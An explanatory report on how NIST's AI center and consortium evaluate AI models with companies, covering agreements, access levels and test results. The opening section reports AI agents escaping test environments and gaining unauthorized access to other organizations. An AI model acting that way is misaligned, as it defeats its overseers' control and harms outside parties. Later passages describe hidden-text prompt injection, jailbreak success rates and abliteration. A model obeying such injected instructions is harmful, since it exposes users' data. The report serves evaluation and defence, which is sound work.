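# How US federal standards bodies and companies jointly evaluate AI robustness, security and transparency

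## What NIST does in AI evaluation, and the terms it uses

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. A center within NIST tests leading AI models, often together with the companies that build them. The companies take part voluntarily, which explains many of the arrangement's benefits and drawbacks.

Federal agencies and AI companies need each other because the agencies want to know what an AI system can do and how it fails, while the companies hold the models. A developer decides who may try a model before release, with which protections switched off, and how much anyone learns about its training. Evaluation became more pressing in 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent (a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which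 hosts AI models. Anthropic then warned that its own models had also left their test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations. House lawmakers cited both incidents as a reason for Congress to understand the risks better when they founded a caucus on AI safety that November, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

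### A measurement agency without regulatory power

NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. Most of its work is unrelated to AI. It calibrates instruments, publishes reference data and sells reference materials, which are samples measured so carefully that laboratories can check their own equipment against them. Other organizations decide whether a product may go on sale.

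The section of the U.S. Code that sets out NIST's AI mission allows the agency to support measurement research and voluntary standards, produce data sets, and set up testbeds where researchers can study the conditions that make an AI system fail or let an attacker in. It also allows NIST to sign cooperative research agreements with outside parties. This authority is the legal basis for much of the joint testing.

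NIST supplies methods, test data, reference results and guidance for AI evaluation. The methods are designed so that two laboratories running the same test get comparable results. The test data sometimes includes data that developers have never seen, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a program that grades models on such exclusive data. Developers can compare their own results with the reference results. The guidance, such as a 2026 draft on running automated tests of language models, is voluntary.

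That section of the Code does not let NIST compel a test, demand a copy of a model or block a release. The risk management framework that Congress told NIST to write is voluntary, and by law the framework may not require anyone to use particular products. *NIST*, a profile of the agency by IEEE, the engineers' professional association, also says that NIST does not regulate industries or enforce standards.

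Federal policy on AI testing has largely kept to this voluntary approach. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to let agencies examine certain new models before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that the order does not require developers to get a license. Its weakness, according to the briefing, is that if a major developer declines, nobody examines its model. The government as a whole is less constrained than NIST. The briefing also says that the Administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and treats this as separate from the voluntary review.

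In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The substitute text prepared for the bill, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorize $20 million a year and expressly deny the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It would also forbid federal, state and local governments from using information a company gives the center to regulate that company's related activities. The reasoning is probably that a company will show more to a tester who cannot punish it. That seems plausible, but it leaves the gap that the Congressional Research Service described, since the company least willing to be tested may be the one most worth testing.

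### Robustness, security and transparency

Robustness, security and transparency come up throughout NIST's AI work. An imaginary AI agent that handles a company's email can illustrate all three. It reads incoming messages, sorts them, drafts replies and can forward files.

*Robustness* is how well the agent keeps performing when inputs, users or conditions differ from those its developers built it for. Suppose they tested it mostly on short messages in English, and a customer writes half in Spanish, quotes forty earlier messages and attaches a scan of a handwritten form. Nobody is trying to trick the agent. A robust agent still files the complaint in the right place, or at least passes it to a person.

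*Security* is how well the agent resists people who deliberately try to misuse it, mislead it or extract something from it. For example, a stranger might send a message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The human recipient doesn't see the instruction, but the agent reads it, and an insecure agent follows it.

*Transparency* is how much outsiders can learn about the system, its data and its tests. A hospital considering the agent might ask which model it runs on, what data the developer trained that model on, how often the agent misfiled messages in testing, and who did the testing. An agent could be robust and secure even if the hospital couldn't find out these things. The U.S. Code's description of model documentation covers much the same items: performance figures, known limits, training and testing processes,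 and results.

Official usage does not always separate robustness from security. The Code puts the ability to "withstand unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks" under a single heading, and NIST staff also speak of robustness against attackers. But the difference matters a lot for test design. To measure robustness, a tester can collect unusual emails that the agent might plausibly receive and count how often it fails. One failure in a thousand may be good enough. An attacker, however, searches for the message that causes that failure, changing the wording after each unsuccessful attempt. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt in this way.

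### Benchmarks, red teaming, safeguards and TEVV

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For the email agent, it might consist of 500 prepared inboxes, each with an instruction and a correct end state. The score would be the share of inboxes that the agent leaves in the correct state. Because the tasks stay the same, evaluators can compare one model with another, or this year's version with last year's. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces its draft guidance, says that consistent practices for running and reporting such tests are "only beginning to emerge".

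In *red teaming*, people or programs play the attacker and look for failures, following up whatever seems promising instead of working through a fixed list of tests. NIST's AI center has automated part of this work with a system that uses evolutionary search, which keeps the most successful attempts, alters them slightly and tries again over many rounds. The system measures how much effort it takes to break a given model. This is more useful than a pass or fail result because almost any model may eventually break, and defenders want to know how soon.

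*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. If the email agent's own user asks for a thousand convincing messages from a fake bank, the developer's refusal training should make the model decline, and an output filter may catch a message the model writes anyway. A model may therefore be capable of something that its released version will not do. An evaluator who tests only the released version may learn how well the safeguards work but very little about what the model could do without them.

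NIST calls all this checking *TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The last two terms are easy to confuse. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, for example that the email agent never sends a file outside the company without approval. Validation means checking that the system suits its intended use. The agent might meet every requirement and still be no help to a legal department that has to find a message from six years ago.

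Because uses of AI differ so much, NIST has begun to offer a procedure for designing tests rather than a single test for everyone. It published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft in August 2026. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, described it in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) as a four-stage method for organizations to build assessments around their own objectives.

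### The laboratory and the center

Two parts of NIST share the evaluation work, and news reports often treat them as one. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) has the long-standing test programs. At the March 2026 presentation, its staff described two that deal with AI, GenAI and Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). GenAI evaluates systems that generate text, images, video and code, including deepfakes. ARIA helps organizations evaluate their own systems and judge the effects of deploying them. ITL also runs the NIST AI Consortium, whose member organizations develop evaluation methods with NIST.

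The AI center tests the leading models. According to the same presentation, it runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and examines how well models resist new attacks on agents. With other agencies, it assesses whether a model has abilities in hacking, chemistry or biology that could be used for military or criminal purposes as well as peaceful ones. It chairs a task force on these questions whose members include the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. A developer would therefore normally go to the laboratory for a score on a common test, and to the center to have government specialists attack an unreleased model.

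The center has changed its name twice. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Its task was to arrange voluntary testing of leading models, before and after release, for "safety, security, and trustworthiness" (quoted in Axios, *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work*, 2025). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mandate centered on national security and American competitiveness. It stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, much the same role as US AISI had held. An industry association welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing, CIO Dive reported, while proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff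 were raising doubts about how much NIST could take on. Since autumn 2026 the center has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center's present tasks appear on its own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*:

- It develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry to write voluntary standards.
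- It signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. The page tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples.
- It compares American systems with those of adversaries, and follows how widely people adopt foreign ones.
- It looks for security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave on cue) and signs of foreign influence.
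- It works on evaluation methods with other agencies, among them the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.
- It represents American interests abroad, against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome and in favor of US dominance in international standards.

The second task depends on the companies' consent, and the center has to ask for access to an unreleased American model. Much of the third and fourth tasks can be done without consent because some leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and test the models. The center's NIST news list for 2026 includes assessments of two of these open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

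There is also some tension between the center's listed duties, because it examines American companies' products for dangers and is supposed to help those companies compete. NIST as a whole has long faced a similar tension, since its general mission is to promote American industry through good measurement. But a developer may well object to an accurate account of what its model can do, which is rarely a problem when NIST sets standards for units such as the volt.

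### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

In the newest name, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Researchers and the industry usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human ability.

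The order changes the term federal agencies use for AI but not its meaning. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, and it would include an ordinary spam filter. The instruction covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes, and *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that it left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. They may change later, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

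NIST now uses a mixture of "AI" and "super intelligence" (SI). Its general AI page is now titled "Super intelligence" but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In November 2026 the center asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system compared with working without one, and "SI-driven" here means only that the help comes from AI. Documents from before the order use "AI" for the same thing, and the laws under which NIST works still do.

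## The agreements between companies and the government

NIST cannot require anyone to hand over a model, so its joint work with companies starts with an agreement. More than 280 organizations have joined a consortium that develops test methods with NIST, generally under a common contract. A company can belong to the consortium without NIST testing any of its products. A much smaller group of leading developers has made separate agreements, under which NIST's AI center tests particular models.

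### The law behind the consortium's contract

Consortium members sign a *cooperative research and development agreement* (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share resources for a research project. Congress first enacted the rules for CRADAs in 1986, and they are in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. A laboratory's director may sign one with companies, universities and other nonprofits, foundations, state and local governments, or other federal agencies.

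The laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not give money to a partner outside the federal government. The outside party may contribute all of these and money. In an AI project, NIST might provide two computer scientists and a test environment, while a company provides the use of a model and some of its engineers' time and continues to pay those engineers.

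The ban on payments probably exists to keep CRADAs separate from the ways agencies normally spend money. The law says that a CRADA is neither a procurement contract nor a "cooperative agreement", which is a form of federal funding similar to a grant. Both have their own rules, which an agency could get around if it were free to pay its research partners through a CRADA. Because of the ban, NIST is not the company's customer in an evaluation and has no payment to withhold if the company answers questions slowly or provides less access than NIST hoped for.

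A laboratory may accept a partner's funds and use them to hire people for the project, and these employees do not count toward the agency's staffing limits. This could help an understaffed agency, but in an evaluation the company being tested would be paying some of the testers. The law deals with conflicts of interest only in general terms, requiring agencies to review their conduct rules, especially for cases where current or former employees negotiate the agreements. NIST's announcements of its testing agreements with AI developers do not mention any payments by the companies.

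Laboratory directors must also give special consideration to small firms and to consortia that include them. They must prefer businesses located in the United States that promise to manufacture any resulting products mostly there. The manufacturing condition suits physical products, such as batteries, better than it suits tests for chatbots.

### What the terms mean for an evaluation

An organization applies to the consortium with a letter describing its role, its expertise and what it would contribute. NIST expects members to provide technical expertise, models, data or products, infrastructure, and space for workshops. It tells applicants to leave proprietary information out of the letter because it will not treat the contents as confidential. A developer therefore cannot safely describe an unreleased model until it has signed the CRADA.

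The contract must name everyone who takes part. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, this includes people who help informally or briefly, and people who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or other members. If a company wants to add a specialist during a project, both sides must first sign an amendment. This causes some delay, but it gives NIST and the other members a clear record of who has had access to shared material.

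#### Secrets and results

The law treats what a company brings to a project differently from what the project produces. For example, a developer might bring an explanation of how its chatbot's filter works, and the project might produce a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter, which NIST's staff discover after hearing the explanation.

If the company's explanation is a trade secret or confidential business information, NIST is not allowed to disclose it, and the law sets no end date for this protection. Without this protection, a company would be unlikely to discuss its defenses with a government laboratory.

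The laboratory director may keep a result of the joint research confidential for up to five years if it would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information had it come from the company. During that time, the director can exempt it from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. A list of phrases that get past a filter would probably qualify, but a score that anyone could obtain by running a public test on a public model probably would not.

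Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend the protection to up to 30 years if a result might need that long to become a commercial product. The law gives nuclear technology as an example, and a language model's test results seem unlikely to qualify. But even five years is long enough for most models to go out of use, so outsiders might not learn of a weakness until it no longer matters. The law allows this secrecy but does not require it, and NIST can publish a result immediately if doing so does not reveal the company's own secrets.

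#### Inventions

Ownership of an invention depends on whose employees made it. If a company's engineer alone invents a method for detecting hidden instructions in email, the company can keep the patent, but it normally gives the government a free license to use the invention for research and other government purposes.

If a NIST scientist made or helped make the invention, NIST may license or transfer its rights to the company. It must offer the company an exclusive license for a field of use that the two sides agreed on beforehand. When there are several partners, as in a consortium, NIST must offer them rights that together cover as much as one such exclusive license. The government again keeps a free, worldwide license.

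NIST can therefore normally keep using a test method no matter who owns it, which is important because its work depends on repeating measurements. Other developers have less protection, because an exclusive license could keep them from using a method that NIST helped to invent. The government can require the license holder to let others use the method, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need that the holder is not meeting. This may not come up often in AI evaluation, since many tests consist of questions and code, for which patents probably matter less than confidentiality.

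The law has no specific rules on who is liable if something goes wrong or on how a partner may leave, so NIST and its partners have to settle both points in the contract. These points matter in AI testing because a model might damage a computer system or a company might withdraw before the testers finish.

### The NIST AI Consortium

In November 2023, NIST invited organizations to join the consortium, then called the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and work began that month. By June 2025, NIST was no longer accepting new letters.

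On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, widened its scope and reopened it to new members. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that the consortium had not been very active in the months before.

The program's emphasis changed along with its name. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), called for guidance on red teaming, benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, and tools for authenticating digital content. The new program includes building an "AI evaluation ecosystem", investing in science that uses AI, and promoting American AI technology. NIST has also removed AI safety, red teaming, fairness, and trustworthy and responsible AI from the list of expertise it seeks from members,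 and added security vulnerabilities.

It would be wrong to conclude from this that the consortium has given up work on dangers. One of its six task groups deals with chemical and biological security, and another studies how language models leak information and succumb to attacks. NIST's descriptions of the groups are as follows:

- **AI TEVV Zero Draft** prepares "zero drafts" on TEVV, which are early versions of standards that NIST will pass on to private standards organizations.
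- **Annotation for AI Risks & Validity** helps to build a tool kit for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in NIST's ARIA program.
- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, and decides which of them are most important.
- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)** works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It looks for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence.
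- **AI Documentation Cards** writes standard templates for describing data sets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and Biological Security**, which NIST is restarting from the earlier consortium, shares new approaches to AI measurement and evaluation in these two fields.

All of these groups work on methods, tools or shared knowledge. None has the job of deciding whether a particular company's model is safe to release. The 2023 notice provided for evaluating "test systems and prototypes", but the purpose was to inform later measurement work. To test a new benchmark, researchers have to run it on some models and see, for example, whether the questions are too easy or whether two laboratories get the same score.

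NIST also limits what members may say about the consortium. The amended CRADA contains a single permitted statement, in which a member says it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new science of AI measurement. The statement includes a disclaimer that NIST gives no endorsements and "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send opinion articles and similar pieces to NIST for clearance before publishing them. NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the agreed wording.

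Without these restrictions, a software company could put "NIST AI Consortium member" in an advertisement, and customers might think that NIST had tested the software. But the restrictions also affect members who are not selling anything. For example, a university researcher who thinks that a task group has chosen a poor method cannot freely criticize the group when speaking publicly as a member.

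The public may also learn less about the consortium's work than NIST promised. In 2023 NIST wrote that this work would be "open and transparent". The current application page omits those words from the corresponding sentence and says that members will receive the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

### Agreements to test particular models

In August 2024, US AISI signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first agreements for testing specific companies' models. A memorandum of understanding sets out how two parties intend to work together, and is often less binding than a contract. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum created a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research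 how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

In May 2026 the center, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary of commerce's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

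The two announcements describe similar access but differ in emphasis. The 2024 announcement is mainly about safety research and mentions cooperation with the United Kingdom. In 2026 NIST put national security first and did not mention the British institute. It said the agreements would help the government understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

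NIST has made the general purpose of these agreements public, but its announcements leave out most of what a reader would need in order to judge how strong they are. They do not say:

- whether a company must submit every major model or may choose which ones to submit
- how long before release the center receives a model
- whether the company has to respond to what the testers find
- who may publish the results, and whether the company can object
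- how either side can end the agreement.

Some public statements describe what companies do but not what they have promised. For example, NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. This shows that many companies cooperate, but a company could provide such a model without being obliged to do the same with its next one.

NIST also did not say in its announcement whether the 2026 agreements are CRADAs, so it is uncertain whether the five-year limit on keeping results confidential applies to them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House also had not released a related document, the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

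#### Meta and the White House accord

Meta was the most prominent company without an agreement in the summer of 2026. Reuters, citing a New York Times article, reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review (*US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, 2026). Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, described Meta as the only major US developer without a formal agreement with CAISI, and its talks with the Commerce Department as tense. Meta was friendlier in public, saying "We hope to sign the agreement soon" (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

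That September, Meta and five other companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and companies' internal controls. It is not a testing agreement with NIST, and signing it does not show that Meta has agreed to let the center test its models.

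Companies can face pressure to sign even voluntary agreements, as Meta did. No law required it to sign, but refusing had a downside once the White House had made its wishes known and Meta's main competitors had all agreed.

### The centers that MITRE runs for NIST

NIST also works with industry through MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that already operates a federally funded cybersecurity center for NIST. In December 2025, NIST launched two AI centers for MITRE to operate, one for manufacturing productivity and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE (2025) says it will work with companies, universities and NIST experts at the two centers.

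These centers are mainly meant to put AI to use. The manufacturing center is intended to make American factories more efficient. The infrastructure center will work on detecting threats in real time, automating responses and predicting failures. Testing is still useful here, since an operator would want to know how often a system misses an attack before relying on it. MITRE can contribute its own laboratory and public tools such as ATLAS, a catalog of methods for attacking AI systems. But the announcement does not assign the centers to test leading developers' models before release.

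### Whether the arrangements favor large companies

One objection to the consortium is that its contract suits large companies better than small ones. Members contribute staff time and other resources, and NIST cannot pay them for these under a CRADA. They also need someone with legal authority to sign the contract, and they must amend it whenever the project team changes. Microsoft can easily spare the staff, but a company with ten employees may have to take an engineer off its product. Large developers also own many of the models and much of the data that researchers need, which could give them more influence over how the tests are designed.

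NIST says membership is open to any organization that can contribute. There is no deadline, foreign organizations can apply, and NIST estimates that the application takes about five minutes. Individuals cannot join on their own behalf. Applicants that do not own a model can offer expertise or data instead. NIST screens applicants and selects from the complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, with reviews probably twice a year. A common contract may even help small organizations, because they do not have to negotiate their own terms against a large company's lawyers.

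The membership partly supports this answer. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reported that the members include state and local governments and nonprofits as well as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. With more than 280 organizations, the group extends well beyond the leading AI developers. But NIST received more than twice that many letters of interest in the first round, and the totals do not show how many small firms applied, were turned down or decided not to sign. The membership list also does not show who does most of the work in the task groups. Open admission answers the complaint that small organizations are shut out, but those that join could still have little influence.

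Large companies have a much clearer advantage in the agreements to test particular models. The five developers that NIST has named are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This is largely because the center is looking for capabilities that could threaten national security and expects to find them first in the most advanced models. Still, the companies benefit from having government specialists examine their models, sometimes before release, and NIST says the agreements encourage voluntary product improvements. A small company that builds an email agent on one of these models benefits only if the developer fixes the problems the specialists find.

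## What access evaluators get to models

What testers can learn about a model depends on the kind of access they have. A developer might give them the public chatbot, an unreleased version, or a version with its safeguards turned off. Some developers publish a model's weights, so testers don't need anyone's permission to test it.

### Five levels of access

Suppose testers want to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a company's network. If they have only the public product, they can ask it for help and count how often it refuses. They can also try jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around refusals. But when the model refuses, testers can't tell how good it would have been at hacking, and once the product is public, criminals can use it too.

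A private interface lets testers send requests to an unreleased model that runs on the developer's computers. The developer then still has time to fix any problems they find. However, the developer decides when access ends and may change the model between the test and the release.

Developers can also provide a version with reduced or removed safeguards. System-level safeguards are separate programs around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Model-level safeguards are refusals the model learned in training. Without either, testers can measure how much the model would help a criminal who had defeated the protections, but they need the public version to find out how hard the protections are to defeat. Such access predates the 2026 agreements. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

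Internal information from the developer might include a description of the training data or the design of a filter. Without it, testers may misread results. For example, a model may solve a hacking exercise by working out the answer or because its training data included a published solution, and its score is the same either way. Testers usually have to trust what the company tells them. NIST wrote in its May 2026 announcement that its agreements support information-sharing, but it didn't list what the developers share.

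Downloadable weights give testers the most freedom. They can run the model on their own computers for as long as they like, repeat a test a year later, and keep their questions from the developer. They can also alter the model to remove its refusals, a technique known as abliteration, but so can criminals who download the same weights. Testers still can't see the training data, and they learn little about the developer's own online service, which may have extra filters.

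### The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The 2024 agreements gave US AISI access to an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it on October 22 of that year. US AISI tested the model jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

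In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, without the safeguards part. They compared o1 with the same models as before, plus the upgraded Sonnet. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with helping on hacking, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with helping on biology.

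The main scores were as follows. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models in the same test.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
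| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. On the same challenges, o1's lead is more informative because o1 solved everything that any other model solved, plus three cryptography problems that no other model solved.

The two figures for o1 at apprentice level are 36%, from the institutes' summary, and 46%, from their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The higher figure would make o1 equal to the best comparison model instead of clearly worse. The table also doesn't reliably show how Sonnet compares with o1. Sonnet scored 57% at improving machine-learning models in November, but the best comparison score in December was 49%, even though the comparison models then included Sonnet. Either US AISI left Sonnet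 out of that test, or a change in the setup lowered its score.

In biology, Sonnet did worse than human experts on most types of multiple-choice questions about practical research. When US AISI gave Sonnet specialist software, the model beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The same kind of software also improved o1's results. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings on either model.

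UK AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards with an attack it had developed against the earlier version, without adapting it. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the upgraded model complied with 77.8% of a set of harmful requests on a single try, and with 97.8% in at least one of five tries. US AISI also got past the safeguards in most cases, using publicly available jailbreaks. The institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

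#### Time and other limits

The institutes describe the time they had only as "a limited period" in their summaries. They spent part of it making sure their own tests worked. Staff tried early versions on practice tasks, read the results for faults, corrected the instructions and the test environment, and then ran the full tests. With o1, problems remained after the full run, so they made more corrections and ran everything again.

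These problems arose partly because OpenAI had given the testers an early version of o1 that often made mistakes when using software tools or formatting its answers. The testers added ways for it to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many tests. This could explain some of o1's low score in software engineering. The early version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, so testing its safeguards would have revealed little about those in the released version.

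The Sonnet test had a different bias. When the institutes designed the software that let models carry out tasks, they focused mainly on the two versions of Sonnet, which may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. They did this deliberately to avoid underestimating how far the new model exceeded existing ones at potentially harmful tasks. This approach is sensible for detecting danger, but it makes the scores unsuitable for a buyer choosing between products.

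Both tests probably understated what the models could do. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected users to discover better techniques after release. They also warned against treating the results as a sign that either model was safe to release. Anthropic and OpenAI received the findings before releasing the models, but the institutes did not say in their summaries whether either company changed anything in response.

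### Later joint tests

Access is simpler when governments jointly test an open-weight model. In October and November 2024, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had made available for download. They used some old benchmarks that leading models had probably already mastered. NIST explained that the aim was to learn how several institutes could jointly run the same test, not to produce new findings about Llama.

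Much less is public about later tests of unreleased American models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some before release and some after, but NIST did not name the models when it announced the figure. Companies sometimes describe the work themselves. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said its work with NIST had revealed two new vulnerabilities in its agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using.

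In July 2026, NIST published a joint US and UK test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The results came out on July 23, so the testers had to work without the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, covers only hacking.

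One test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark that gives a model known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

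The other test was an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, though, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

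The testers ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot hosted it. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models. They also capped the amount of text a model could process in each attempt at the network attack, which may have put models that work through problems at length at a disadvantage. UK AISI planned to put Kimi K3 through the same tests as other open-weight models once Moonshot had published the weights.

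American companies' cooperation still mattered in this test because the institutes ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, a version the public can't get. With the safeguards on, some of those models might have refused to attack anything, which would have made Kimi K3 look stronger by comparison.

### Testing Chinese models without an agreement

CAISI began assessing Chinese open-weight models in September 2025 with three from DeepSeek, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It ran the weights locally instead of using the developer's online service. That November, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's best model. In 2026, CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

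For the 2025 assessment, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

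By April 2026 the comparison was more favorable to DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, as similar in overall ability to an OpenAI model from December 2025 and similar in hacking ability to an Anthropic model from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore roughly six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

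The gap depended heavily on the test. These are some of the scores from the GLM-5.2 assessment, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking contest problems (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 42% | 78% |
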